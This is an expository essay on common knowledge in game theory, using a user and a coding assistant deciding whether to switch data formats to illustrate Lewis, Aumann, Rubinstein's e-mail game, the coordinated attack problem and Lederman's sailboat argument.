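# Common knowledge and its role in game-theoretic models of human-AI interaction

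## What common knowledge is and what game theory uses it for

A fact is common knowledge between two parties when both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. The idea matters most in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. Game theorists usually assume that the parties have common knowledge of the rules and the rewards, and often of each other's rationality. Models of a person working with an AI system rest on the same assumption.

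### The data-format example

A user and a coding assistant each maintain half of a program. Each must decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to move its half to a new data format. If the format is ready and both move, each gains 2. If only one moves, the two halves are incompatible, so the one that moved loses 4 and the other gets 0. If neither moves, both get 0. If the format is not ready, anyone who moves loses 4 whatever the other does.

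When the format is ready, the outcomes look like this, with the user's number first:

| | Assistant moves | Assistant stays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **User moves** | 2, 2 | −4, 0 |
| **User stays** | 0, −4 | 0, 0 |

The user and the assistant are the *players*. A *strategy* is a player's complete plan of action, which here is either "move" or "stay". The numbers are *payoffs*, which measure how much each player values an outcome. A *best response* is a strategy with the highest expected payoff, given what the player expects the other to do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis described an equilibrium as a combination in which nobody wishes he had acted differently once he learns what the others did.

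Let q be the probability the user assigns to the assistant moving. If the format is ready, moving has an expected payoff of 2q − 4(1 − q), or 6q − 4, while staying has a payoff of 0 whatever the assistant does. So moving is worthwhile only if q is at least 2/3, and the same calculation applies to the assistant. (If the user is also unsure about the format, the 2/3 applies to the probability that the format is ready *and* the assistant moves.) There are three equilibria: both move, both stay, or each moves with probability exactly 2/3. Lewis took a case with much the same structure from Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag together or rabbits alone, and if one deserts, the others get no dinner.

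Suppose a test run establishes that the format is ready, and the user and the assistant both see the result. Suppose also that the user thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant has seen it, and expects the assistant to stay if it hasn't. Then q is at most 1/2, moving is worth at most −1, and the user stays. If the assistant knows that the user has seen the result but also knows about the user's doubt, it predicts that the user will stay, so it stays too. Both know that the format is ready, and the assistant knows that they both know, but they each miss out on 2 because the user is unsure whether the assistant has seen the result.

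### Mutual knowledge and the barbecue puzzle

A puzzle shows what the pair lack. The mathematician J. E. Littlewood published a version in 1953 and noted that it was already well known. Logicians often tell it about children with muddy foreheads, but the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) is about diners at a barbecue.

Three diners, Cathy, Jennifer and Mark, can each see the others' faces but not their own. Cathy and Jennifer have sauce on their faces and Mark doesn't. The cook announces that at least one of them has a messy face, and that he will ring a bell repeatedly until anyone who is messy has wiped it off. Nobody moves at the first ring, but Cathy and Jennifer both reach for a napkin at the second.

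Cathy reasons, "Suppose my face is clean. Then Jennifer sees two clean faces. She has heard that somebody is messy, so she would know it is her and would have wiped her face at the first ring. She didn't, so my face is messy." Jennifer reasons the same way about Cathy.

The cook announced something all three already knew. Cathy could see the sauce on Jennifer's face, Jennifer could see the sauce on Cathy's, and Mark could see both. That somebody was messy was already *mutual knowledge of depth 1*, which means that everyone knew it. But it was not mutual knowledge of depth 2, because Cathy did not know that Jennifer knew. For all Cathy could tell, her own face was clean, and in that case Jennifer saw two clean faces and did not know that anyone was messy. After the announcement, Cathy knew that Jennifer knew. Without it, Cathy could conclude nothing when Jennifer sat still at the first ring,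 because Jennifer would have had no reason to move even if she saw two clean faces.

If there are k messy diners, "somebody is messy" is mutual knowledge to depth k − 1, but not to depth k, before the cook speaks. The cook's public statement makes it mutual knowledge at every depth, and the messy diners reach for their napkins at the kth ring.

Private messages don't create common knowledge, even when they are long. Lederman (2017), in *Common Knowledge*, discusses classroom cases from the philosopher Daniel Greco. A professor asks her students to write down the name of a US state without conferring. Each gets $10 if they all write the same one, as long as it isn't the state they are in. If she tells the whole room that she grew up in Maine, the students have an obvious answer. If she instead whispers it to each student and adds that she is telling nobody else, they all know the same fact,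 but it isn't common knowledge. She could also whisper to each student that she has told everybody about Maine, but that this student is the only one who knows she has. Each student then knows that they all know (depth 2), but the fact still isn't common knowledge. She can reach any finite depth by lengthening the whisper.

Many authors conclude that no finite depth amounts to real openness. Lederman is less sure, and he sees considerable appeal in the reply that students never reach the depth the story assigns to them, because they stop following the whispers after a few layers or doubt that their classmates can follow them. He also points out that the whispering is strange, which may explain some of the contrast. The barbecue puzzle doesn't have this weakness, because one can calculate exactly which depth is missing and what follows from supplying it.

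### Three definitions

The sociologist Morris Friedell gave the first mathematical treatment of common knowledge in a 1967 technical report, which he published in 1969. Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis in 1969, and Stephen Schiffer developed his own version in 1972. Schiffer called it "mutual knowledge", so in some older work that phrase means common knowledge. The economist Robert Aumann brought the idea into economics in 1976 with a four-page paper, *Agreeing to Disagree*. Their work produced three definitions that are in use.

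Common knowledge can be defined using a list of possible states of the world, where an event is the set of states in which it happens. K(E) is the event that everyone knows E. Mutual knowledge of depth 2 is K(K(E)), depth 3 is K(K(K(E))), and common knowledge of E is all of these together. Nobody can know something false in this framework, so each further K can remove states from the set where the chain holds but never add any. If the list of states is finite, the set stops shrinking after finitely many steps, so the whole infinite chain can be checked in finitely many steps.

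Aumann described each person's information by dividing the states into groups, where the person cannot tell apart the states within a group. This division is the person's *information partition*. A person knows an event E if every state in the group containing the true state belongs to E. Knowing, in this sense, depends only on which states the information rules out, so the definition applies to programs as well as people.

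Each of the three diners' faces is either clean or messy, which gives eight states. Each of Cathy's groups is a pair of states that differ only in her own face. In the true state, only Cathy and Jennifer are messy. Cathy can't rule out the state in which only Jennifer is messy, and in that state Jennifer couldn't rule out the state in which nobody is messy. A chain of two steps therefore leads from the true state to one in which "somebody is messy" is false, so the diners' knowledge that somebody is messy fails at depth two. Aumann called a state *reachable* if a chain of this kind, of any length, leads to it.

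He then showed that E is common knowledge exactly when E contains every reachable state. The proof starts from the fact that person 1 knows E if E contains 1's group. Person 1 knows that 2 knows E if E contains all of 2's groups that overlap with 1's group. Person 1 knows that 2 knows that 1 knows E if E contains all of 1's groups that overlap with those, and so on. Each further "knows that" requires E to contain the states one more step away, so the whole chain holds if and only if E contains every reachable state.

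Before the cook speaks, every one of the eight states is reachable from every other, and the diners have no common knowledge about their faces. The announcement eliminates the all-clean state. The remaining seven states form a *self-evident event*, one that everyone knows has happened whenever it happens. The silence after the first ring is also a public event. It eliminates the three states with exactly one messy face, because that diner would have reached for a napkin, leaving the four states in which at least two faces are messy. Only one remains of the two states Cathy could not tell apart at the start.

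The reachable states form the smallest self-evident event that contains the true state. Aumann's definition therefore means that E is common knowledge if some self-evident event has happened and E follows from it. Aumann's example is an event at which both people are present and see each other there. For the user and the assistant, it could be a test result appearing in a session both are reading, when each can tell that the other is reading it. Sending the result to each in a separate notification would not be enough.

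This all assumes, as Aumann acknowledged, that the partitions themselves are common knowledge. Each person has to know what the other is in a position to learn, know that the other knows this, and so on. Aumann argued that this assumption loses no generality, because a full description of a state already includes how each person gets information in it. He is right mathematically, but a model of a user and an assistant with just two states, "ready" and "not ready", leaves out how each gets information. In such a model the assumption is substantive, and it requires the user to know what the assistant can see.

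**A finite basis.** Lewis built the chain up from something finite. Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, quotes his definition and reconstructs the argument. A fact is common knowledge in a group if some state of affairs A holds such that:

1. everyone in the group has reason to believe that A holds;
2. A indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe that A holds;
3. A indicates to everyone that the fact is true.

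In Lewis's terminology, A "indicates" X to a person if having reason to believe that A holds would thereby give that person reason to believe X. He called A a *basis* for common knowledge, and the cook's announcement is an example.

Let A be the appearance of the passing test in the shared session. By conditions 1 and 3, both parties have reason to believe that the format is ready. Lewis also assumes that the two have reason to believe they share background information and standards of inference, closely enough for A to indicate the same things to both. By condition 2, A indicates to the user that the assistant has reason to believe A. The user can therefore infer that the assistant has reason to believe whatever A indicates, including that the format is ready. So A indicates this to the user as well, and by condition 1 the user has reason to believe that the assistant has reason to believe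 that the format is ready. The same reasoning applies to the assistant. A indicates the new conclusion to both of them, so repeating the steps gives the next layer, and the one after that.

Vromen found that Lewis never derived the step from one layer to the next, which relies on shared standards, so one has to accept it as an axiom. Cubitt and Sugden, in *Common knowledge, salience and convention* (2003), derive it from two more basic assumptions. The first is that if A indicates something to one person, that person has reason to believe A indicates it to the others. The second is, roughly, that people can apply ordinary deduction to each other's reasons. Both look reasonable for two colleagues with similar training, but the first is much less obvious for a person and a language model, since they may infer different things from the same log line.

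The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives proofs that the endless chain and Aumann's definition pick out the same events, provided that what people know is true, that they know what they know, and that they know what they don't know. In the same framework, a Lewis basis implies the whole chain, and a self-evident event is the typical basis. Cubitt and Sugden object that this translation loses what is distinctive in Lewis's account, where the chain consists of *reasons* to believe. A person can have a reason to believe something without ever thinking it, so nobody needs to hold infinitely many beliefs. This removes one of the standard doubts about whether people can have common knowledge at all, but it also makes the conclusion weaker. Lewis later called the name "common knowledge" unfortunate, because nothing in his definition guarantees knowledge or even truth.

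### Payoffs, rationality and strategies

The phrase "the game is common knowledge" can mean several things. The weakest reading covers the rules and payoffs: the user and the assistant both know the table above, know that both know it, and so on. A stronger reading adds *rationality*, in the narrow sense that each player picks a best response to its own beliefs. The strongest also adds the players' strategies, so that it is common knowledge that both will move. The standard results differ in how much knowledge they require of each of these.

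*Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, a survey by Eddie Dekel and Faruk Gul, explains that assuming only common knowledge of the payoffs and of rationality is equivalent to iterated deletion of strongly dominated strategies. This procedure removes any strategy that does worse than some alternative whatever the others do, then repeats on the smaller game that remains. If the format is not ready, one round leaves only staying, because moving always gives a payoff of −4 and staying always gives 0, so neither player needs to think about the other.

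If the format is ready, the procedure eliminates no strategies, because moving is a best response when q is above 2/3 and staying is a best response when q is below it. All four combinations survive, including the one in which the user moves and the assistant doesn't. Two rational players with common knowledge of the payoffs and of each other's rationality can therefore end up with −4 and 0. Neither has made a mistake, because what they knew allowed them to have different expectations.

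### How much a Nash equilibrium needs

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) looked for the weakest assumptions about players' knowledge that guarantee an equilibrium, and found that common knowledge plays a much smaller role than people had supposed. Many theorists had written as though equilibrium required common knowledge of the strategies, on the reasoning that each player does its part because the other does, who does so because the first does, and so on. Aumann himself had claimed in 1987 that the common knowledge assumption "underlies all of game theory and much of economic theory", a claim he took back in the 1995 paper.

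"Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium" begins with the almost trivial observation that if each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will do, then their choices form a Nash equilibrium. This follows from the definition, since each player is choosing a best response to what the others actually do. The players need mutual knowledge of the choices only to depth 1, and they need not know that the others are rational.

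In the main theorem for two players, neither knows for sure what the other will do, so each has a *conjecture*, a probability for each of the other's possible actions. If the payoffs, both players' rationality and both conjectures are mutual knowledge of depth 1, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

The data-format example shows why. Let q be the user's probability that the assistant moves, and p the assistant's probability that the user moves. If q is above 0, the user thinks the assistant may move. The user also knows the assistant's payoffs and conjecture, and knows that it is rational, so moving must be a best response to p, which means that p is at least 2/3. If q is below 1, the same argument applied to staying shows that p is at most 2/3. The assistant's knowledge of the user puts matching limits on q. All of these limits hold only when p and q are both 0, both 2/3, or both 1.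 Those are the three equilibria, and the argument uses no knowledge beyond depth 1.

This no longer holds with three or more players. Aumann and Brandenburger then needed common knowledge of the conjectures and a *common prior*, meaning that the players started from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have since observed. Their example shows that mutual knowledge of the conjectures to any finite depth cannot replace common knowledge. Rowena and Colin each show heads or tails, and Rowena wins if the coins match. Matt, the third player, can take a safe 2 or bet on a match, which pays him 3 if he is right and 0 if he is wrong. In the game's only equilibrium, the two coins are independent and fair, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt takes the safe 2. But Aumann and Brandenburger construct beliefs under which Matt thinks a match has probability 3/4, so he values the bet at 2.25 and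 takes it. The players are then not in equilibrium, even though they know each other's conjectures, share a common prior, and have common knowledge of their rationality. One can extend the construction to make the conjectures mutual knowledge to any finite depth. Depth 1 is therefore enough for a user with one assistant but may not be enough for a user with two.

Polak (1997) showed in *Epistemic conditions for Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and common knowledge of rationality* that in games of complete information, roughly those where the payoffs are common knowledge, the Aumann–Brandenburger conditions imply common knowledge of rationality, even though the theorem does not list it as an assumption. The two-player result therefore avoids common knowledge of rationality only when the payoffs are not common knowledge. That may well be the normal case for a person and an AI system, but most models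 don't describe it.

The other reason is that assuming a player knows another's conjecture is demanding, as Aumann and Brandenburger themselves pointed out. Their best example was a car buyer who knows which sales statistics the salesman has seen, and so knows what he expects her to do, but they added that they didn't want to make too much of the story. The theorem also takes the conjectures as given, so it doesn't help a user and an assistant work out whether they are in the equilibrium with a payoff of 2 or the one with a payoff of 0.

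The user should move if the assistant is likely enough to move, which depends on how likely the assistant thinks the user is to move, and so on. Common knowledge that both will move would stop this regress, and Lewis made common knowledge of this kind part of his definition of a convention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, philosophers and social scientists have made only limited progress in explaining where such knowledge comes from.

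### How much backward induction needs

One solution is for the user to choose first and for the assistant to see that choice before making its own. If the format is ready and the user has moved, the assistant gets 2 by moving and 0 by staying, so it moves. The user can foresee this and moves. To foresee it, the user has to know that the assistant is rational, knows the payoffs, knows that the format is ready, and will see the user's move, but there is no regress of expectations about expectations.

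Reasoning from the last choice back to the first is called *backward induction*, and it needs more layers of knowledge as the game gets longer. The standard example is the centipede game. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, Alan and Fiona alternate for up to four turns, starting with Alan, and each turn the player can stop the game or pass. If both pass every time, each gets 3. If Alan stops at once, each gets 1. But Fiona does better by stopping at turn four than by passing. Alan foresees this, so he would stop at turn three. Fiona foresees that, so she would stop at turn two. Alan therefore stops at turn one, and each gets 1.

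The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri worked out in 1993 how much knowledge is enough for this. The player moving at each turn must be rational, know the game, and know what the next player to move will know. At turn four, Fiona only has to be rational and know the game. At turn three, Alan has to know that about her. At turn two, Fiona has to know what Alan will know at turn three, and at turn one, Alan has to know what she will know at turn two. These chains of knowledge are finite, and the longest is that Alan knows that Fiona knows that Alan knows that Fiona knows the game.

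Bicchieri, along with Ken Binmore and Philip Reny, also argued that *more* knowledge can undermine the prediction. Suppose the game and the players' rationality are common knowledge, but Fiona gets to move at turn two because Alan has passed, which a rational Alan with that knowledge would never do. Something she took for certain is false, and she can't tell what, so she has no firm basis for predicting his next move. With only the finite knowledge in Bicchieri's conditions, she can explain his pass by inferring that he didn't know enough about what she knew, and stopping is still her best choice. Bicchieri concluded that the prediction fails if the players have too few or too many layers of knowledge.

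Defenders of the classical argument reply that a player should look only at the rest of the game, because earlier moves are in the past. This position is consistent, but it requires Fiona to learn nothing about Alan from watching him play. That is hard to accept for a user whose assistant has just done something that no sensible assistant was expected to do.

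## Proofs and arguments that strict common knowledge is out of reach

The cook in the barbecue puzzle created common knowledge with one announcement, because the diners all heard it together. Two parties who can only send each other messages have no such shared event. Computer scientists and economists have proved that in many such cases no number of messages can create common knowledge.

### The coordinated attack problem

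The standard example comes from the computer scientist Jim Gray, who described it in 1978. Two generals have camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose his army. Initially, neither general plans to attack, and they can communicate only by sending messengers, whom the enemy may catch.

General A sends General B a message proposing an attack at dawn. If it arrives, B knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows it and won't risk attacking alone. So B sends an acknowledgment. If that arrives, A knows that B knows, but B doesn't know whether it arrived and so can't be sure A will attack. A could acknowledge the acknowledgment, but then A wouldn't know whether that message arrived. Halpern's survey *A computer scientist looks at game theory* points out that each further pair of acknowledgments adds one more level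 of "A knows that B knows", and that the generals never reach common knowledge this way.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, ruled out cleverer schemes with two results. One shows that under any set of rules that never lets a general attack alone, whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. A general who attacks knows that he is attacking, and since the rules never let anyone attack alone, he also knows that the other is attacking. The joint attack is therefore a self-evident event, and self-evident events are common knowledge whenever they happen.

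The other result is that when communication is not guaranteed, no fact can become common knowledge unless it would have been common knowledge without any communication. Suppose seven messages have arrived and no more will. The sender of the seventh can't tell whether it arrived, so they can't rule out that only six did. If only six did, the sender of the sixth can't rule out that only five did. The same reasoning continues down to the case in which no messages arrived. That case is reachable, in Aumann's sense, from the case with seven messages, so the same facts are common knowledge in both.

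*Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern, Moses and colleagues, 1999) explains how the two results combine. If no message gets through, neither general attacks, so the attack is not common knowledge. It therefore isn't common knowledge after any number of messages either, so the generals never attack.

This proof assumes that the generals may not run any risk of attacking alone, even one in a billion. The problem includes no payoffs, so they cannot weigh that risk against the value of a victory. If they could accept a small risk, A could send a hundred messengers and attack at dawn regardless, and B could attack if even one arrived.

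### Rubinstein's e-mail game

In *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), the economist Ariel Rubinstein added payoffs, so that players can take a risk when it is worth taking, but they still fail to coordinate. His game is much like the data-format example. Moving has a payoff of 2 if both players move and the format is ready, and −4 otherwise.

Suppose the format is ready with probability 0.4, and only the user learns whether it is. If it is ready, the user's computer automatically sends the assistant a message. Each side's computer then automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations. The network loses 10% of messages, so eventually one is lost and the exchange stops. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer received and decides whether to move.

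If the format is not ready, the user stays. If the assistant has received no message, either the format is not ready (probability 0.6) or it is ready and the first message was lost (probability 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04). The probability that the format is ready is therefore 0.04/0.64 = 0.0625. Even if the user is certain to move when the format is ready, moving is worth about −3.6 to the assistant, so it stays.

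Next, take a user who knows that the format is ready but has received no confirmation. Either the first message went missing, which has probability 0.1, or it arrived and the confirmation went missing, which has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Given that no confirmation came, the probability that the first message went missing is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.526. In that case the assistant has received nothing and stays, so the probability that the assistant moves is at most 0.474. The user needs this probability to be at least 2/3 in order to move, so the user stays.

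An assistant that has received the first message, but no reply to its confirmation, faces the same numbers. Its confirmation went missing with probability 0.526, and a user who received no confirmation stays, so the assistant stays too. The same calculation applies to a user with one confirmation, an assistant with one reply, and so on. At every step, the player's latest message is more likely than not to have gone missing, and the previous step shows that the other player would then stay, so neither player ever moves, however many confirmations arrive.

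When the format is ready, an average of nine messages arrive before one goes missing. After n arrivals, the format's readiness is mutual knowledge of depth n. The pair can therefore expect about nine levels of mutual knowledge, but they act as though they had none. A more reliable network doesn't help, because if the loss rate is ε, the probability that the player's latest message is the missing one is 1/(2 − ε), which is above one half for any loss rate above zero.

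The result depends on the payoffs. The induction works because the loss from moving alone is larger than the gain from moving together. If that loss were 1 instead of 4, a player would need only a 1/3 chance that the other moves, so a probability of 0.474 would be enough, and both could move as soon as the first message arrived.

The result also depends on there being no limit on the number of confirmations. Lederman's *Common Knowledge* cites Rubinstein's remark that players can coordinate if the exchange has to stop after a fixed number of messages, as everyday communication always does. Suppose the user and the assistant turn confirmations off, and the user's single message arrives with probability 0.9. If the assistant moves whenever it gets the message, the user's expected payoff from moving when the format is ready is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.4, so the user moves. An assistant that has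 the message knows that the format is ready and that the user is moving, so it moves too. They do better with one message than with dozens, because a missing confirmation is no longer a reason for doubt. Common p-belief, which replaces knowledge with a high enough probability, is a more general solution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Binmore and Samuelson (2001) found that if sending messages or paying attention to them lowers a player's payoff, long exchanges either don't happen or go unread.

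Rubinstein himself thought the result clashed with what we would expect people to do, since both players would surely move if 17 messages had arrived. This could mean that common knowledge matters enormously for coordination, or that something is wrong with the assumptions. One easily overlooked assumption is that the players' rationality is common knowledge, which the induction needs in order to cover every number of confirmations. The user stays at the second step because a rational assistant would have stayed at the first. The assistant stays at the third because it expects the user to have reasoned like this, and each further step adds another layer.

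### The alarm-clock game

In both of these examples, common knowledge is out of reach because messages can be lost. Farestam and Gurov (2025), in *Unattainability of Common Knowledge in Asymmetric Games with Imperfect Information*, constructed a game between a human and an AI in which there are no messages.

The human has an alarm clock with two buttons. "Reset" turns the alarm off, and "toggle" switches it from on to off or from off to on. The clock has no indicator, and the human may have rolled onto a button while asleep, so in the morning the human doesn't know whether the alarm is on. The AI can read the state of the alarm at every moment but can't see which button the human presses. All of this is common knowledge.

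If the human presses reset once, both know that the alarm is off, because the human knows what reset does and the AI can read the state. Farestam and Gurov proved that this fact never becomes common knowledge, however many times the human presses reset.

Suppose the alarm was off in the morning and the human has pressed reset twice. A chain of five steps leads from this situation to one in which the alarm is on:

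1. The human can't rule out that the alarm started on.
2. If it started on, the AI saw it go off at the first press and remain off at the second. Either button would have turned it off, so the AI can't rule out that the first press was toggle.
3. A human who pressed toggle and then reset can't rule out that the alarm started off, in which case the toggle turned it on.
4. If so, the AI saw the alarm go on at the first press and off at the second. It can't rule out that the second press was also toggle.
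5. A human who pressed toggle twice can't rule out that the alarm started on, in which case it went off and then on again, and is on now.

So for all the human knows, for all the AI knows, for all the human knows, for all the AI knows, for all the human knows, the alarm is on. That it is off is mutual knowledge of depth 4 but not of depth 5. With one press the chain has three steps, and each further press adds two. After n presses the fact is mutual knowledge of depth 2n, but not of depth 2n + 1. (If the alarm started on, the chain begins at the second step, and both depths are one lower.)

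The gap arises because the AI knows everything about the alarm, the human knows everything about the button presses, and neither sees what the other sees. Whenever the alarm goes from on to off, the AI loses track of which button the human used. Farestam and Gurov compare this to a channel that loses information.

The game threatens cooperation much less than the e-mail game does, because it has no payoffs and nothing the players do depends on the fifth level. It is also easy to fix. If the AI could see the presses, or if the clock had a light that the human could see, and both knew about the change, a single press of reset would make it common knowledge that the alarm was off. But the arrangement is familiar. A coding assistant that can read the current files, but not the commands its user ran to change them, is in much the same position as the AI with the clock.

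### Whether finite minds can hold infinitely many beliefs

None of these proofs rules out common knowledge between people who are looking at the same thing. The best-known objection to that possibility is that the human mind is finite. The psycholinguist Herbert Clark wrote in 1996 that common belief can't describe anyone's mental state because it would require infinite mental capacity.

Lewis's account avoids this objection because its levels are reasons to believe, linked by implication, and nobody has to think through them one by one.

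Lederman (2017), in *Uncommon Knowledge*, argues that a person can actually know infinitely many things. He knows, for example, that there is not exactly one unicorn, not exactly two, and so on for every number. Any theory of knowledge has to allow for this, and one that does can probably also allow for infinitely many levels of "she knows that he knows".

One might reply that a single belief, that there are no unicorns, accounts for all of these, and that common knowledge has no equivalent. Lederman considers this reply in his other paper and suggests where an equivalent might come from. When a couple start shouting in a restaurant, the two people at the next table both take in the scene, which includes the quarrel and the fact that both of them are taking in the scene. Every level follows from that, much as it follows from a self-evident event.

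The philosopher Robert Stalnaker went further and argued that infinitely many levels are easier to hold than six, because a person who believed something up to the sixth level but not the seventh would have to keep in mind a bizarre possibility in which only the seventh fails. Lederman doubts this. For all he knows, any number of creatures could live on other planets, and he keeps these infinitely many possibilities open without strain. So Stalnaker hasn't shown that common belief takes little mental effort, but Clark's objection still fails. A serious argument against common knowledge would have to apply even to people with unlimited mental capacity.

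### Lederman's sailboat

Lederman uses a game show example to argue that strict common knowledge is out of reach. The contestants, Roman and Columba, are perfect reasoners. They can see each other's faces and the middle of the stage, and each has a button. The hosts bring out a toy sailboat with a mast 100 cm tall, then replace it with another boat chosen at random. If the new mast is taller than 100 cm and both contestants press, each wins $1,000. A contestant who presses alone, or presses when the new mast isn't taller, pays $100. Today's new mast is 300 cm tall.

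It is obvious to both that the mast is taller than 100 cm, and obvious that it is obvious to both. Nearly everyone who has written on the subject holds that when a fact is out in the open like this, people who are openly perfect reasoners have common knowledge of it. Lederman assumes that this is true and derives a contradiction, using three premises:

1. Roman and Columba know whatever follows logically from what they know, at least as far as the argument requires.
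2. If the mast looks a certain height to one of them, then for all that person knows, it really is that height.
3. If the mast looks a certain height to one of them, then for all that person knows, it looks 3% shorter to the other.

The 3% is based on the psychology of perception. Lederman supposes that when two masts differ in height by 3%, people can tell which is taller 80% of the time, which roughly matches published measurements. Being right 80% of the time isn't knowledge, just as nobody knows that a coin weighted 80% towards heads will land heads. The argument would work with any difference above zero. The hosts explain all of this to both contestants before the game, so the premises are also public and, by the assumption Lederman is attacking, common knowledge.

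Suppose the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman. By premise 3, for all he knows, it looks 291 cm tall to Columba. Roman knows that premise 3 applies to her as well. If it looks 291 cm tall to her, then for all she knows, it looks 282 cm tall to him. So for all Roman knows, for all Columba knows, it looks 282 cm tall to Roman. Each further step lowers the height by 3%, to 274 cm at the third step and 97 cm at the 37th. By premise 2, a person to whom the mast looks 97 cm tall can't rule out that it *is* 97 cm tall. "The mast is taller than 100 cm" is therefore not mutual knowledge of depth 38, so it isn't common knowledge. But it was plainly out in the open, so the assumption must be false.

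This is another chain of reachable states, with small differences in appearance in place of lost messages. The argument allows people to be sure of their own minds. Roman can know exactly how the mast looks to him, as long as he doesn't know exactly how it looks to Columba. An earlier argument by the philosopher Timothy Williamson has a similar structure but, unlike this one, implies that people sometimes know things without knowing that they know them.

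Lederman then extends the argument. Varying width, curvature and colour as well as height leads from a boat to a sheet of canvas hanging from a pole, so it isn't common knowledge that the object is a boat. Varying volume and pitch leads from speech to animal noises, so an announcement doesn't make it common knowledge that anyone said a word. One can also distort Roman's appearance little by little until he looks like a rock. Since rocks don't know anything, it isn't common knowledge that Roman knows anything. It follows that he and Columba have no common knowledge at all.

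The extensions need stronger premises than the original. People have many sources of information about whether Roman is a rock, so Lederman has to suppose that some small uncertainty remains after they combine all of them, and that the size of this uncertainty is itself out in the open. He accepts that real people rarely, if ever, have open information of this kind, and that he hasn't proved that they never have common knowledge. He claims to have refuted the view that nothing in principle stops two people in an open situation from reaching ever higher levels. The original argument also does not rule out the first 37 levels, and it is hard to think of anything two people do together that needs more.

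The philosopher Daniel Immerman replied in 2021 that people often know enough to stop the descent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains his argument, people consider many appearances impossible from the start. It is as if Roman and Columba knew that somebody had stolen every boat with a mast between 100 and 300 cm. Immerman calls this "knowledge of gaps" and thinks it is common.

To see how a gap helps, suppose the hosts own only 50 cm and 300 cm masts, and a 300 cm mast never looks shorter than 270 cm to anyone. If the mast looks 270 cm tall to Columba, she knows it is the 300 cm one, so she knows it looks at least 270 cm tall to Roman. Premise 3 is false at that point, and the chain stops.

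Immerman's reply works only if the gap is itself common knowledge. If Roman thinks that Columba might not have heard which masts the hosts own, then for all he knows she can't rule out a mast of 260 cm, and the descent can start again. If the contestants learned about the gap from an announcement, Lederman can apply his argument about speech to that announcement. The reply therefore shows that the sailboat argument fails for people who already have some common knowledge. This is an important limit on the argument, but the reply doesn't explain how people came to have that common knowledge.

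### Text on a screen

People and AI systems mostly communicate in writing, and one might hope that the sailboat argument doesn't apply to text. A mast can look slightly shorter than it is, but there are no small steps between the messages "ready" and "not ready".

Using whole units doesn't by itself block the argument. In a variant of the sailboat game, Lederman has the contestants write down their estimates of the mast's height, and the hosts pay out only if both numbers are above 100, the mast is taller than the test mast and both contestants press. People write whole numbers, but each contestant sees only their own. Someone who writes 300 therefore can't rule out that the other wrote 299, someone who writes 299 can't rule out 298, and the argument continues downward as before.

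The case is different when both parties read the same words. A language model receives text as a sequence of separate symbols, which don't vary slightly between readings. The user sees shapes on a screen, but software draws them from a fixed set of letters, with nothing halfway between an "a" and an "o". Both parties have every reason to know this, which makes it harder to argue from a word being distorted little by little until it becomes a smudge. Text therefore has the kind of gaps Immerman describes, and his reply is more convincing here than it is for sailboats. The reply still requires both parties to take the alphabet and the working of the screen as common knowledge from the start.

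Uncertainty about timing also prevents common knowledge, even when the message itself is clear. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2024) describes a message containing only "yes" or "no" that always arrives after either one second or two. The recipient doesn't know when the sender sent it. Two seconds after sending it, the sender knows that the recipient has received it. But the recipient may have received it only at that moment, and would then think it possible that the sender sent it one second ago and isn't yet sure it has arrived. So the sender doesn't know that the recipient knows that the sender knows that the recipient has received it. The sender does know this a second later, but each further level takes another second, so only finitely many levels hold at any given moment.

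Halpern and Moses had found the general reason in 1990. When a fact is common knowledge, everyone knows that it is common knowledge, so everyone has to start knowing this at the same instant. If the parties can't be sure of the timing to that precision, nothing new ever becomes common knowledge. Perfectly synchronised clocks and dated messages would solve the problem, because both parties could wait until the latest time a message could arrive, but this fails if the clocks differ by an unknown amount, even a millisecond. Gonczarowski and Moses observe that nothing proposed in a video call is therefore common knowledge when the call ends, and that two people who look each other in the eye and shake hands on a deal don't have common knowledge of it.

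They take this as evidence that the definition is wrong for situations that change over time. Their replacement drops the requirement that the parties know things at the same moment. The sender, *when sending*, must know that the recipient, *when reading*, will know that the sender, when sending, knew, and so on at every level. A note that takes seven or eight hours to travel by carrier pigeon meets this condition if pigeons always arrive. The new definition agrees with the old one in situations where nothing changes.

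The proposal is attractive because a millisecond of doubt seems unlikely to matter to people who have hours to act, but it requires certain delivery. Gonczarowski and Moses acknowledge that it doesn't create common knowledge in the e-mail game. Between a user and an assistant, a message is delivered only when the recipient reads it, and the assistant usually can't tell whether the user read a message or was looking away from the screen.

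### How people coordinate anyway

People do agree on plans by e-mail, and contestants like Roman and Columba would surely press their buttons. If common knowledge is out of reach, something else must explain both behaviors.

Lederman's explanation is that rationality is not common knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary of his *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*. He accepts that generals with common knowledge of their rationality would never attack, but gives a simple model in which generals who lack this common knowledge do attack. In the e-mail game, he lets a player be of an "irrational" type that takes the cooperative action even when its expected payoff is lower. If one player assigns this type a high enough probability, the two can coordinate after finitely many messages.

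In the data-format example, suppose that the user has received one confirmation and thinks it at least 2/3 likely that the assistant moves once it has heard that the format is ready, without working through the induction. The user knows from the confirmation that the first message arrived, so moving is worthwhile for the user. If the assistant is perfectly rational but knows what the user thinks, it will move once it has a reply to its confirmation, because it then knows that the user received the confirmation and will move. Three messages are enough for both to move, and the assistant only needs a reputation for being less than perfectly rational. Lederman concludes that common knowledge of rationality is a useful simplification for building models, but is generally false of real people.

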